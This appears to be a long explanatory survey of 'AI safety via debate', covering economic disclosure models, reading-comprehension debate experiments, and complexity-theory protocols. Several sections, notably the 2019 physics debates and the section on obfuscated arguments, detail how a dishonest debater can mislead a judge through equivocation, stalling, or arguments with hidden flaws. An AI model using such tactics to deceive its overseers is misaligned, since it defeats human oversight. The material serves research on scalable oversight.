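Judges may also start out prejudiced. Botelho (2001), in *Strategic behavior at trial*, describes two models of a naive jury that reach different conclusions about such prejudice. In the model by Froeb and Kobayashi, gathering evidence is like paying to toss a coin whose bias is in dispute. Each litigant reports only the tosses that help its case, and the jury mistakes the reports for a random sample. In their numerical examples, even a prejudiced jury ends up estimating the coin's bias accurately, because the litigant whose side the coin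 favours pays less on average for each supporting toss and so reports more of them.

Farmer and Pecorino changed the form of the bias and got the opposite result. In their version, the jury's bias multiplies the estimate it would otherwise reach, and competition can make the initial bias worse. If a judge starts out fond of beaches, good evidence for Alaska may still change the verdict. A judge who gives every point about beaches extra weight is much harder to correct, because the same bias distorts how the judge weighs the debaters' evidence.

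### Which rules make the best use of two facts

So far the judge could take in everything the parties chose to reveal. In *Debates and Decisions*, Glazer and Rubinstein (2001) ask what happens when there is time for only two facts. In their model, five equally weighted facts each favour one of two outcomes, and the right outcome is the one that at least three facts favour. The debaters know all five facts, and the judge knows none. A debater cannot lie and can reveal only facts that support its own side.

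The facts can combine in 2⁵ = 32 ways. For each format, Glazer and Rubinstein looked for the judging rule that gives the fewest wrong verdicts across all 32.

| Format | Fewest possible wrong verdicts |
|---|---|
| One debater presents two facts, and the other is silent | 4 |
| Both debaters present one fact at the same time | 5 |
| One debater presents a fact, and the other replies with one | 3 |

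In the one-speaker format, the best rule is to accept two favourable facts only if both come from the group {1, 2, 3} or both from {4, 5}. A speaker with three favourable facts always has two in the same group, so a speaker with a good case always wins. A speaker with exactly two wins in four of the ten possible combinations, when both facts are in the same group. Under the more obvious rule of accepting any two favourable facts, that speaker would win in all ten.

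The best rule for a debate with a reply is odder. Let Bob speak first for Bali, and let Alice answer for Alaska.

| Bob opens with | Alice wins only if she answers with |
|---|---|
| Fact 1 | Fact 2 |
| Fact 2 | Fact 3 or 5 |
| Fact 3 | Fact 4 |
| Fact 4 | Fact 2 or 5 |
| Fact 5 | Fact 1 or 4 |

If facts 1, 2 and 4 favour Bali, Bob opens with fact 1. Alice can't truthfully answer with fact 2, so Bob wins, as he should. If only facts 1 and 3 favour Bali, Alice can beat fact 1 with fact 2 and fact 3 with fact 4, so Alaska rightly wins. The rule gives the wrong result for three combinations of facts. Bob wrongly wins if only facts 1 and 2, or only facts 3 and 4, favour Bali, and he wrongly loses if only facts 1, 3 and 5 do.

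A judge who only counted facts would see one for each side in nearly every debate and learn almost nothing. Under this rule, the judge also learns from the reply Alice didn't make. If Bob opens with fact 1 and Alice answers with fact 3, the judge can infer that fact 2 favours Bali, because Alice would have used it if she could. The judge can infer this even though the facts are unrelated and fact 3 matters as much as fact 2.

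People seem to reason a little like this. Glazer and Rubinstein asked 58 students at Tel Aviv University about a debate over which of two television channels was better. The opponent had cited an expert's report on Tuesday's programmes, and the student could answer with an equally good report on Wednesday's or Thursday's. About 69% thought Wednesday's was the stronger reply, presumably because skipping Wednesday would suggest that its programmes favoured the opponent's side.

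Having an opponent prevents only one wrong verdict in 32, though, and only under a rule that people would be unlikely to think of. Glazer and Rubinstein expect real judges to use rules that are easy to put into words. Their example has five cities, two in the Far East and three elsewhere. A natural rule for debate is that a reply must come from the same region as the point it answers, and this gives seven wrong verdicts. Requiring a single speaker to present two cities from the same region gives four, so in this example a natural rule for debate does worse than a natural rule for one speaker.

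### Feature debate

Kovařík and Carey brought the problem of limited time into the study of AI debate with a model they call feature debate. In this model, a world is an endless list of features, each with a value between 0 and 1. The correct answer to a question is the value of a function f of those features, which is also between 0 and 1. For a yes-or-no question, f is always 1 or 0.

1. Both debaters see the whole world and announce answers, a for Alice and b for Bob.
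2. They take turns revealing the value of one feature, until each has had N turns.
3. The judge works out e, the average value of f across all the worlds that fit the revealed features.
4. Alice's reward is |e − b| − |e − a|, and Bob's is the same number with the opposite sign. The debater whose answer is closer to e therefore wins.

Kovařík and Carey leave lies out of their model because an opponent could expose one, and the judge can check one feature per debate and punish a false report. The judge knows how likely each possible world is and updates correctly on each feature, but doesn't account for debaters choosing what to reveal.

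With enough turns, both debaters do best by telling the truth. Suppose f depends on at most N features. Alice can then reveal all of them in her own turns, and nothing Bob adds can change the result, so e equals the true value of f. If her answer was also the true value, her reward is |f − b|, which is positive unless Bob gave the true answer too. Bob can do the same, so any false answer loses to an honest opponent.

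The guarantee fails if the debate is even one round too short. Suppose there are three hidden switches, each equally likely to be on or off, and the answer is 1 if an odd number of them are on and 0 otherwise. All three are on, so the true answer is 1. Each debater has two turns. Alice answers 1 and reveals two of the switches, while Bob answers ½ and reveals irrelevant features. The last switch could still make the total odd or even, so the judge's estimate stays at ½. Alice's reward is |½ − ½| − |½ − 1| = −½, so she loses even though she told the truth. The best strategy for both debaters is to answer ½, which is wrong by ½ however the switches are set. For other questions that need one more feature than a debater can reveal, the error can be as large as 1, the maximum.

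The debaters had four turns between them, enough to reveal three switches, but Bob had no reason to help. In the hotel example, Alice could prove the truth with one statement, whereas here the debater who wants the truth known runs out of turns.

Some questions are harder to argue from one side than the other. A holiday with several connections works only if every connection does, so a debater who says it works may have to prove each one, while the opponent only has to avoid helping with the proof. Kovařík and Carey also describe stalling, in which a dishonest debater raises an unlikely problem and the honest one has to spend one or more turns explaining why it doesn't matter.

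Time limits distort even a simple weighing of pros and cons. If each piece of evidence is independent of the others, the judge can add up their strengths as log-odds, the logarithm of the odds in favour of an answer. Each debater presents its strongest pieces, one per turn. Suppose the judge starts undecided, Alaska has two points worth 2 each, and Bali has ten points worth 0.5 each. All the evidence favours Bali by 5 to 4, which makes Bali the better choice with a probability of 73%. With two turns each, the judge hears 4 for Alaska and 1 for Bali, and becomes 95% confident in Alaska. Bali doesn't pull ahead until each side has nine turns.

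A developer could check a debate for problems by reversing the speaking order. Kovařík and Carey show that if this greatly changes the debaters' rewards, the debate is probably far from tracking the truth. The pros-and-cons example would pass this test, however, because the judge hears the same points in either order.

### Making a larger claim

Debaters in these models can only reveal one fact at a time. Glazer and Rubinstein mention a format that avoids this limit and produces no wrong verdicts. The first debater claims that three facts are in its favour, and the second wins only by showing that one of them isn't. A first debater with a good case can name three facts that do favour it and win, while one with a bad case has to include a false claim, which the opponent can expose. The judge hears two short speeches and has to check at most one fact.

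The same idea would solve the problem with the switches. Alice could state that all three are on and challenge Bob to name one that is off, and the judge could check that switch. Kovařík and Carey likewise think that debaters need to be able to make high-level claims that an opponent can later prove false. Irving and colleagues' original proposal already allows this, which makes it more promising than feature debate suggests. But because facts no longer have to come out one by one, the method depends much more on the opponent being able to find the false part of a claim.

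Together, these models imply that debate should help most in experiments where the decisive facts are hidden from the judge, both debaters can see them, and the judge can check them once a debater has quoted them. Debate should help less when there are too few turns to present those facts, or when the honest debater overlooks them.

### Debates about stories the judge can't read

Researchers have tested this mostly with QuALITY, a collection of multiple-choice questions about long texts. Many of the texts are old science-fiction stories, so a judge who hasn't read one can rarely guess the answer from general knowledge. The hard questions are those that most people got wrong after 45 seconds with the text but everyone got right with unlimited time.

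The earliest results were discouraging. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), people who knew a text wrote one argument for the correct answer to a question about it and one for a wrong answer. Judges who hadn't read the whole text then chose between the two answers. The arguments didn't make the judges more accurate, but excerpts that the writers had picked from the text did. In a follow-up the same year, the group added a round of counterarguments, and judges were about as accurate with the debate as without it.

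The benefit of the excerpts fits the economic models, since the judge can rely on an excerpt no matter who chose it. An explanation written to persuade lacks that advantage, and one good explanation on each side may leave the judge as unsure as before.

Michael and colleagues tested debate under much better conditions. Their 19 participants included 12 members of New York University's debate team, and each person served as both debater and judge. The judge saw two possible answers to a question about a story averaging 27,700 characters. Each debater could write up to 750 characters per turn, including up to 250 characters of quotation. The software highlighted verbatim quotations so that the judge knew they were genuine. In each round, the two debaters together could show the judge at most about 1.8% of an average story.

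Judges could ask questions and decide when to stop. They reported their confidence in each answer and scored more points for higher confidence in the correct one, minus a small penalty for each extra round. In consultancy, the single expert had twice the space per turn, so the judge could read as much per round as in a debate.

Judges were right 84% of the time after debates and 74% after consultancies. The researchers didn't separately test direct judging, but they did ask judges for their opinion before any arguments. In 91% of debates, judges were nearly undecided at that point, giving each answer a probability between 45% and 55%. The comparison between debate and consultancy isn't perfectly controlled, because the consultancies began in June 2023, four months after the debates. Practice probably doesn't explain debate's lead, though, since judges had more experience by the time the consultancies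 began.

Debates were also 68% as long as consultancies and used 61% as much quoted text. Judges did better in debates even though they saw less quoted text, which is good evidence for premise 1. The opposing debater showed the judge the right passages, which a consultant defending a wrong answer had a strong incentive to leave out. Michael and colleagues attribute 52% of the errors in human consultancy to consultants obscuring the relevant evidence.

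The remaining errors in debate show where the premise can fail. In 46% of them, the honest debater missed an important argument or quotation. If better debaters had avoided all of these errors, accuracy would have risen from 84% to about 91%. In 33% of the errors, the judge stopped after one round or immediately after switching answers, so nobody had a chance to reply. The penalty for continuing doesn't seem to justify stopping so early, because under the scoring rule, a well-calibrated judge who could move from 80% to 90% confidence would gain enough to offset the penalty for five more rounds.

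When GPT-4 replaced the human debaters, debate and consultancy did equally well. Michael and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 was not yet skilled enough at deceiving a judge or exposing deception, or that their prompts failed to bring out these skills. Consultancy looks safe when the consultant is bad at deceiving the judge, and debate adds little if the debaters can't expose each other's deceptions.

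### More persuasive debaters

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) got better results from AI debaters in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. They used QuALITY again. Two language models that could read the story debated for three rounds before a judge that couldn't, which was either a person or a language model. A program marked quotations as verified only if they matched the story word for word.

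Human judges chose the right answer 88% of the time after debates, compared with only 60% when they saw just the question and the two answers. For AI judges, the gap was equally large, at 76% and 48%. Both did worse after consultancy than after debate. Unaided people did better than chance, which suggests that some questions hint at their answers, so the judges in the earlier experiment, who felt they were guessing, may have known slightly more than they realized.

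Khan and colleagues also varied how persuasive the debaters were. In one method, a debater wrote several versions of each statement and used the one that another model rated most likely to convince a judge. This method did not use the correct answers, and it helped debaters on either side. The judge was right more often when both debaters were more persuasive, but judges in consultancy did not become more accurate as the consultant became more persuasive.

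This is probably because the debater with the correct answer has more to gain from searching the story carefully. Its opponent can also improve its wording, but it can't find a passage that doesn't exist, and the program exposes an invented one. Choosing the best of several statements is much weaker optimisation than training a model to win, though, so the experiment can't rule out that stronger optimisation would teach debaters to exploit the judge.

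### Why the results differ

Verified quotations can't be the whole explanation, because the judges in Parrish and colleagues' experiments benefited from excerpts but not from the arguments about them. The number of exchanges probably mattered too. In the first experiment, each side made only one argument, so nobody could answer a misleading use of an excerpt. The follow-up allowed only one round of counterarguments. Khan and colleagues' judges read three rounds of debate, and Michael and colleagues' judges could keep asking questions until they were satisfied, although some stopped too soon.

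The skill of the debaters probably mattered too. Debate had an advantage over consultancy when the debaters were experienced humans, but not when they were GPT-4 with ordinary prompting. In Khan and colleagues' experiments, verdicts became more accurate as the debaters became more persuasive. This would make sense if the main risk when evidence is hidden from the judge is that the honest side overlooks a passage. But the experiments differed in their debaters, judges, formats and comparison conditions, so nobody can say how much each contributed.

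The studies used different comparisons, which alone could make similar results look different. Parrish and colleagues tested whether arguments helped people who already had some of the text, while Michael and colleagues compared debate with an adviser who was wrong half the time (consultancy). Khan and colleagues compared debate with both consultancy and direct judging, as did Kenton and colleagues. Kenton and colleagues' results fit the prediction, since debate clearly beat direct judging only when the judge couldn't see the text.

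QuALITY suits debate unusually well because both debaters have the complete evidence, they defend opposite answers, and a program can instantly verify quotations. Few questions about a scientific result or a company's plans come with a single document that contains the answer. A model might also rely on something it learned in training and can't quote, in which case the judge can't check the claim against a source.

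Even a genuine quotation proves only that the words appear in the story. A character who says "I never trusted him" may be lying, or may be talking about somebody else. Michael and colleagues chose questions that needed more than a sentence or two of context, so their debaters often had to argue about what a passage meant. The economics of disclosure is less reassuring about disputes of this kind. *Adversarial decision-making* (2016) models a court that chooses between rival interpretations of the same evidence, and finds that its decisions are biased towards the less likely and more extreme one. The bias disappears as the evidence grows or as the court gets better at telling which interpretation fits the evidence.

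## Whether a false case can be refuted in a few steps

Letting a debater make a large claim and challenging the opponent to find the false part saves time only if the opponent can find it. Premise 2 is that the opponent can find the flaw and show it to the judge in a few steps. Most of the evidence comes from complexity theory, the branch of computer science that studies how much time and memory different problems need. The earliest results strongly favoured debate because they assumed that debaters had unlimited computing power. When that power was limited, a dishonest debater could build arguments whose errors nobody could find. Researchers have since designed rules that defeat many of these arguments, but the rules also reject some true ones.

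### How a short exchange can settle a huge question

A problem belongs to the class P if a computer can solve it in a number of steps that grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the question. Irving and colleagues use P to represent what a judge can work out alone. For many harder problems, the judge can't find an answer but can check one. For example, no known method quickly finds the factors of a 600-digit number, but anyone given two candidate factors can multiply them to check. The class NP contains yes-or-no problems for which a single witness can prove a "yes" by giving the judge something to check quickly.

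A witness can't settle every question. Suppose Alice claims that Black can force a win from some position in Go. Showing the judge a good first move isn't enough, because the judge would also need to know that every White reply fails. An opponent can help by playing the reply most likely to refute her. If H is the judge's checking procedure and q is the question, Alice wins a debate with one statement each when

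∃x ∀y H(q, x, y) = 1,

which means that there is a statement x that satisfies the judge whatever Bob says in y. Each further turn adds another "there is" or "for every". If the number of turns can grow with the length of the question, debate reaches PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, even if it needs an astronomical amount of time. Irving and colleagues' theorem is that for every problem in PSPACE, some judge limited to P will reach the right answer if both debaters play optimally.

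A small example is counting the primes up to 20. There are eight, but Alice claims there are nine. She has to split her claim into parts, and Bob chooses which part to challenge.

| Alice's claim | How she splits it | What Bob challenges |
|---|---|---|
| 9 primes from 1 to 20 | 5 from 1 to 10, 4 from 11 to 20 | 1 to 10 |
| 5 primes from 1 to 10 | 3 from 1 to 5, 2 from 6 to 10 | 6 to 10 |
| 2 primes from 6 to 10 | 1 from 6 to 7, 1 from 8 to 10 | 8 to 10 |
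| 1 prime from 8 to 10 | 9 is prime, 8 and 10 are not | 9 |

The judge only has to check that each split adds up and that 9 is 3 × 3. Alice can't hide a wrong total, because if the parts add up to it, at least one of them must be wrong too. For primes up to 2¹⁰⁰, about 100 rounds of halving would be enough, whereas checking every number would take more than 10³⁰ tests. The same method makes a long chain of steps quicker to check. Alice states the result at the halfway point, and Bob says which half contains the mistake.

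If a debate has ten turns, with ten possible statements at each, there are ten billion possible debates, and the judge sees only one. That debate is good evidence only if Bob would have used a better line of argument had one existed.

"Optimal play" assumes that Bob knows which half is wrong in the game with primes. In general, he would have to count the primes in each half to find out. He can do this in the theorem because it assumes both debaters have unlimited computing power. Irving and colleagues call the theorem only an analogy. It shows that a weak judge need not limit what debate can settle, but it doesn't establish that any real model could play Bob's part.

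### The physics debates of 2019

In the second half of 2019, a team at OpenAI tried debate with human debaters. The questions came from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short, confusing problems that need little mathematics. One asks what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube with a large air bubble inside it melts. (It stays the same.) Two people who understood the problem argued for different answers, one of them honestly, before a judge who didn't understand it. In *Writeup*, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues say they wanted judges to be right more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes of reading. They set the target that high because they wanted honesty to have a clear advantage, not just a small statistical edge.

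Free-form debates didn't work reliably, even with intelligent and motivated judges who spent about an hour on them. Because the researchers were looking for failures, these debates are better evidence of what can go wrong than of how often it does. Dishonest debaters dodged questions, pretended not to understand them, and kept returning to the strongest part of their case. The team responded with a stricter format. Each debater made a few short claims, the opponent objected to some of them, and the next round dealt with only one disputed claim. The winner of the last round won the debate.

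This stopped debaters from changing the subject, but they could still change what their words meant. In one debate, the dishonest debater argued that when air escapes from an iceberg floating in a tub, the iceberg sinks lower, so its displacement increases and water spills out. "The iceberg" can mean the ice alone or the ice with its air. The displacement of the ice alone does increase, but water spills only if the displacement of the ice and air together increases, which it doesn't. Whichever step the honest debater attacked, the dishonest one could choose the meaning that made that step true.

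The team's remedy was cross-examination. A debater may question a copy of its opponent, saved when the opponent made the statement. The copy has no record of which step is under attack, so it can't choose a meaning that avoids the objection. If it answers "only the ice", the honest debater attacks the step from displacement to spilling. If it answers "ice and air", the honest debater uses the fact that the air has left to attack the claim that the whole thing sinks lower. If different copies give different answers, the honest debater shows the judge the contradiction. People can't be copied as language models can, so the human debaters had to go back and replay the debate whenever an answer surprised the other side.

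Cross-examination also helps in theory. If the debaters have unlimited computing power, it expands the class of problems debate can decide from PSPACE to NEXP, which includes problems whose shortest proofs are exponentially long. The judge still can't read a full description of what the two sides are discussing, but a dishonest debater can no longer exploit this.

Beth Barnes played both sides of a debate about how far water would squirt from two pipes. She was confident that, without friction, the distances had to be equal, because otherwise one could build a perpetual motion machine. Her dishonest side used Bernoulli's principle, which relates a fluid's speed to its pressure, to argue that one pipe would squirt farther. Her honest side was fairly sure this was wrong but couldn't say where the error was. A judge might have found the perpetual motion argument more convincing overall. But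 debate is supposed to narrow the dispute to one small claim so that the judge doesn't have to compare whole arguments, and the honest side didn't know which claim to attack.

### Arguments whose error nobody can find

In December 2020, Barnes and Christiano concluded in *Debate update* that this was a general problem. As far as they could tell, a dishonest debater could do the same for every physics question they had been studying. They called such a case an obfuscated argument. Bob's sixty-page itinerary for Bali is an example.

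Suppose, for example, that Alice claims a 600-digit number is prime when it is the product of two large primes. Both debaters can run a quick test that shows she is wrong, but the test doesn't reveal the factors. Alice divides the possible values of the smaller factor into ten ranges and claims that each contains no factor. Nine of these claims are true. Bob has to challenge one, but he can only guess which is false. Alice then divides that range into ten, and they repeat the process. After six rounds, Bob's range has one chance in a million of still containing the factor, and hundreds of rounds remain.

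A judge might learn to distrust this trick, because factoring is well known to be hard. Barnes and Christiano also give a method that works for any false answer F. Alice picks a statement A that is as likely to be true as false, and makes two claims, "A" and "if A, then F". In logic, an "if … then" statement is false only when its first part is true and its second part is false. Since F is false, exactly one of her claims is false, but Bob can't tell which without knowing whether A is true. Alice then supports each claim with two more, using further uncertain statements B and C, which gives four claims, only one of which is false.

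| Facts that neither debater knows | The one false claim |
|---|---|
| A is false, B is true | If B, then A |
| A is false, B is false | If "if B, then A", then A |
| A is true, C is true | If C, then "if A, then F" |
| A is true, C is false | If "if C, then (if A, then F)", then "if A, then F" |

Each row is equally likely, so a random challenge succeeds one time in four. Every further level doubles the number of claims without adding a false one. After ten levels there are 1,024 claims, and a judge who examines one of them will almost certainly find that Alice told the truth about it.

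The dishonest debater's strategy is similar in informal arguments, which don't use nested conditionals. The debater looks for a plausible claim that would be true if its answer were right and has about an even chance of being true if that answer is wrong. It argues that the claim is true and supports its answer, then defends that claim in the same way. Eventually it is either defending something true or has introduced enough false assumptions to prove whatever it likes.

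A subtler version is possible when the claim is about a quantity, because the liar can spread the error across its parts. Suppose the debaters know the total number of primes in a long interval but can only estimate the number in each part. Alice overstates the total by 8 and divides the excess evenly between the two halves, then between their halves, and so on. After ten rounds there are 1,024 intervals, and only about 8 of them contain an error, so an opponent who has been guessing which half to examine has less than a 1% chance of having reached one.

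A rule against long arguments that nobody can check would also exclude arguments that honest debaters need. Barnes and Christiano wrote out two honest arguments about physics, and each had about 30 claims with less than half the tree filled in. An error in any one of many of these claims could have invalidated the conclusion. A dishonest opponent could therefore say, "There is a mistake in there somewhere, but I can't tell you where," which is what an honest opponent says about an obfuscated argument. A judge who lets unrefuted arguments stand lets the obfuscator win, but rejecting arguments on suspicion lets the dishonest critic win.

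It is uncertain how often this would happen in practice. Most of the people who failed to find the errors had built the arguments themselves, and nobody systematically asked other experts to try. But the logical recipe doesn't depend on anyone's skill at physics, and an expert's reasons for a belief are often hard to turn into steps a layperson could check. For example, a physicist may reject an approach because similar ones have gone wrong before, which can be a good reason even though it doesn't identify a faulty step.

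Barnes and Christiano concluded that if the debaters have limited computing power, the judge can trust a large argument only if it is small enough that a random search would find a single flaw, or robust enough that its conclusion holds unless it has many flaws. They thought many important decisions couldn't be justified by arguments of either kind.

### Writing the argument out in full

One way to stop Alice from hiding an error is to make her write down every step. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) describes a debate in which Alice writes a complete argument in steps that a person could check. Bob names one step that he thinks is wrong, and a person checks only that step. "Doubly efficient" means that the judge does very little work and the honest debater does little more than it would take to solve the problem. The honest debater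 can win even if its opponent has unlimited computing power.

One example is a review of studies on whether caffeine helps students learn. Alice follows a plan that tells her to exclude studies with clear methodological flaws. People disagree about what counts as a clear flaw, so for each study she predicts how likely a person is to see one. Suppose she says 75% for a study she leaves out, and Bob objects. Human raters then check the study for flaws. If close to 75% of them see a clear flaw, Alice wins. Otherwise, Bob does.

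Small errors in these predictions could add up over a long review. The theorem therefore requires what mathematicians call a Lipschitz condition. If the probability of each human answer changes by at most δ, the probability of the final result must change by at most K × δ, for some number K. The number of human judgments grows with K² and not with the length of the argument, so when K is small, a very long argument needs no more of them than a short one. In the worst case, though, K is as large as the number of steps, and the method doesn't reduce the number of human judgments.

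The number of human answers required can be large even though it doesn't grow. With K = 1, the published protocol requires millions of them to settle one disputed step. Theorists usually choose such constants to make a proof simple, so a practical version could probably use far fewer, but we can't tell how many from the theorem alone.

A more basic limitation is that Alice has to write everything out. For example, a programmer would have to document why each piece of a large program works, in enough detail to answer every plausible criticism in advance. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that the version of an argument a person can judge may be far too long for an AI to produce, even if another AI could judge a short version. Debaters would then want to break the problem into parts and expand only the disputed ones, which would make obfuscated arguments possible again.

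### Putting odds on the steps

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) keeps the short debates, but Bob only has to say how likely each part of the argument is to be true, rather than find the error.

1. Alice answers the question, and Bob estimates how likely each answer is to be right.
2. Alice breaks her claim into a few subclaims that together would settle it.
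3. Bob assigns probabilities to the subclaims.
4. Alice chooses a subclaim and says whether Bob's probability for it is too high, too low or about right.
5. The debate moves to that subclaim, and they repeat steps 2 to 4 until it is simple enough for a person to judge.

Alice gains if she correctly says whether Bob's probability is too high or too low, and she gains more if his error is larger. The rules also compare Bob's probability for a claim with those he later gives for its parts, so he can't change his estimate unnoticed.

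Suppose Alice has an obfuscated argument with ten subclaims, one of which is false, and neither debater knows which. Bob gives each a 90% chance of being true. Alice picks one and says that 90% is too low. She gains 0.1 if the subclaim is true, which happens nine times out of ten, and loses 0.9 if it is false, so on average she gains nothing. Under the older rules she would have won 90% of the time, because Bob had to find the false subclaim. Here she has to find a mistake in Bob's odds, which she can't do because she doesn't know which subclaim is false either.

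A dishonest Bob can also use the same odds to protect himself. Suppose Alice's argument is sound, and its conclusion depends on ten subclaims that are all true. Bob says that exactly one is false, gives each a 90% chance of being true, and concludes that Alice is wrong. His estimate for the conclusion is completely wrong, yet he is off by only 0.1 on any subclaim she could challenge. The rules compensate by making later rounds worth more, but the honest side's advantage becomes small and takes many debates to detect.

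For this reason, the guarantee for a truthful Alice requires her argument to be stable, meaning that if each subclaim's probability of being wrong is at most ε, the conclusion's is at most ρ × ε, for some fairly small ρ. The first version of the paper defined stability in a way that made its main theorem incorrect. A revision in July 2026 fixed this by using each subclaim's separate probability instead of its probability given the others.

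A false claim doesn't benefit from instability. Whatever argument Alice uses, some Bob with only moderately more computing power than she has can keep her winnings low. But the rules reject a true claim if Alice can't find a stable argument for it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this as erring on the side of safety. They suggest that debaters could use computer-checkable proofs to settle mathematical subclaims, where every step matters, and keep this kind of debate for less exact evidence.

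The guarantee against lies is limited in three ways. First, it holds on average over many questions, so Alice may still lie successfully on some of them. Second, Bob's strategy depends on Alice's, so training would have to let him adapt to each version of her. Game theorists call this a Stackelberg equilibrium, where one player commits to a strategy and the other responds. Third, the proof shows that a suitable Bob exists but gives no practical way to find him, because it builds him with a procedure that needs the true answers. The bound on his computing needs also contains the factor 2³ᵠ, where q is the number of subclaims in each round, and this factor is about a billion with ten subclaims.

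### Rejecting fragile arguments

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) describes a simpler protocol that removes the first two of these weaknesses by letting Bob object to the argument's structure. When Alice breaks a claim into subclaims, Bob can either show that her conclusion depends too heavily on a few of them, in which case she loses at once, or pick a subclaim at random and continue the debate there.

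One example is a claim that the judge will accept if most of the published papers on it are correct and support it. Suppose there are 99 papers, and Alice says that 66 of them are correct and support the claim. If the claim is false, at most 49 really do, so Alice must be wrong about at least 17 of her 66. Bob doesn't need to know which ones, because if he checks one of the 66 at random, he has a slightly better than one in four chance of finding a paper she is wrong about. Sixteen such checks would catch Alice about 99% of the time.

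If Alice says only 50 papers support the claim, a single false entry would overturn the majority, but Bob would have to check all 50 to be sure of finding it.

| Papers that Alice says support the claim | False entries if the claim is false | Chance that one random check finds one |
|---|---|---|
| 99 | At least 50 | At least 51% |
| 66 | At least 17 | At least 26% |
| 55 | At least 6 | At least 11% |
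| 50 | At least 1 | At least 2% |

Li and colleagues measure fragility using fractional block sensitivity. They give each subclaim a weight so that every set of subclaims whose reversal would change the conclusion has a total weight of at least 1. The sensitivity, ρ, is the smallest possible total weight of all the subclaims. When Alice claims 66 papers, every such set contains at least 17 of them, so each needs a weight of 1/17 and ρ is 66/17, or about 3.9. When she claims 50, reversing any one would change the conclusion, so each needs a weight of 1 and ρ is 50. Bob picks subclaims in proportion to their weights, which gives him at least a 1/ρ chance of choosing a false one. An argument that needs all of its steps, such as a simple chain of reasoning, has a ρ equal to the number of steps, which is the worst possible value.

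If each paper's correctness is also in dispute, Alice splits that claim into subclaims too. After d levels, the chance that Bob is still pursuing a false claim is at least 1/ρᵈ. With 99 subclaims at each of three levels, the full tree ends in 970,299 small questions. If ρ is 4, a single debate has at least a 1 in 64 chance of exposing a lie, and about 300 debates have a 99% chance of exposing it at least once.

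Honesty is now each debater's best strategy whatever the other does, and this holds on every question, not only on average. A truthful Alice always wins if she can find a robust enough argument and answer its subclaims. Bob can follow his instructions without studying her strategy. Training should also be easier, since neither debater has to keep adapting to changes in the other's strategy.

Bob's part is so mechanical that a computer program could play it. He calculates the weights and samples at random, as an auditor samples invoices, and he doesn't need to understand any of the papers. This makes the protocol hard to obfuscate, but it also means that the guarantee depends little on Bob being a clever opponent. Li and colleagues leave open whether Bob could do better by using his ability to solve the same problems as Alice.

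They do prove that nobody can do much better without a further assumption. Suppose an argument has d levels and every step has a sensitivity of at least ρ. To settle the claim correctly with probability at least 1 − ε, Bob and the judge together must ask at least (1 − 2ε)ρᵈ questions about what a person would say. With ρ = 4, three levels and 90% accuracy, that is at least 52 questions. This holds even if Bob is honest and can see the whole tree. Whatever questions they choose, they will rarely look at some set of small claims that would reverse the conclusion if those claims were false.

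The proof treats human judgment as a black box, so one can ask a person a question but can't inspect how they reached the answer. If the judge followed a known formula, a debater could use the formula to prove much more. Computer scientists showed in the early 1990s that an untrusted system with no opponent can convince a judge of the answer to any problem in PSPACE. Their proof needs access to the judge's procedure, and it fails when the procedure includes consulting a person. Li and colleagues think it implausible that anyone could inspect human judgment in this way, though some weaker departure from the black-box assumption might help.

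In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) object that debate needs two equally able systems, at least one of which has a reason to tell the truth. They ask whether one system could be enough, even with a black box. In their method, a single system proves its answer to a judge who spot-checks a few of the human judgments behind it. This works if the answer would stay the same even if a small share of those judgments were wrong. If the share of errors the answer can tolerate is halved, the judge needs roughly twice as many checks. No such method works for every problem, because when an answer depends on every human judgment, the judge would have to check them all.

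This condition is a special case of low sensitivity, as Li and colleagues point out. The two papers approach the problem from opposite directions, but both end up relying on robust arguments, as Barnes and Christiano had suggested. The usefulness of debate therefore depends heavily on how many true claims have robust arguments. A conclusion supported by several independent lines of evidence usually has one. The claim that a computer program is safe may not, because one bad line of code can make the program unsafe. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest supplying overlapping tests so that the case doesn't depend on any single test. That would help with errors that many tests would detect, but not with an error that appears only on a single unusual input.

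### How little the judge has to read

Human judges have limited time, so it also matters how much of a debate they have to read. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) defines debate query complexity as the smallest number of bits (single yes-or-no symbols) that a judge must inspect to reach the right verdict. The debate itself can be any length.

In one form of cross-examination, Alice writes out a whole computation, with the result of every elementary step. Bob then gives the address of one step that he says is wrong. The judge reads the address, Alice's result for that step and the two inputs that went into it. If the computation has s steps, the address takes log₂ s bits and the check takes three more. The judge therefore reads 23 bits for a computation with a million steps, and 43 for one with a trillion.

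This also works for the hardest questions that debate can settle. The debaters hold their usual exchange, and Alice then writes out the calculation by which the judge would have decided it. Bob points to a mistake in that calculation, and the judge checks one step of it. The theorem says that the problems a judge can settle by reading a number of bits proportional to log n, where n is the length of the question, are precisely those that debate can settle efficiently at all. (Strictly, the class is PSPACE/poly, which allows the judge some fixed advice for each length of question.)

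According to Brown-Cohen and colleagues, a judge needs around 20 queries for a question a million bits long. That is the minimum for any question of that length whose answer depends on every bit, and the number rises with the length of the calculation the judge has to check. Letting the judge pick bits at random would reduce the number of queries very little.

The result addresses the worry that the judge would have to read too much, but it doesn't address obfuscation, because it assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power and Bob therefore always knows which address to write. Twenty bits, less than three letters of ordinary text, are enough for the judge only because the format fixes what every bit means, and a debate in English has no such format.

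### The judge's last decision

Each of these protocols ends by putting a small question to the judge, and each proof assumes the answer is correct. In Irving and colleagues' theorem, the judge is an algorithm that never makes a mistake. Brown-Cohen and colleagues allow human answers to vary in their protocol for written-out arguments, but then define the truth by the proportion of people who say "yes". They leave open whether their results would hold if people answered some questions wrongly. In the two later debate protocols, the last subclaim counts as true if the human judge accepts it. A "lie" in these theorems is therefore a claim that conflicts with what the judge would say about the smallest questions, and a debater who repeats the judge's mistakes counts as honest.

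The small questions may not be easy either. In Barnes and Christiano's honest physics arguments, the debaters' widest disagreement on any final claim was between about 100% and 96% confidence. To side with the honest debater, the judge often had to be at least 99% sure of a claim, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably unreasonable to ask.

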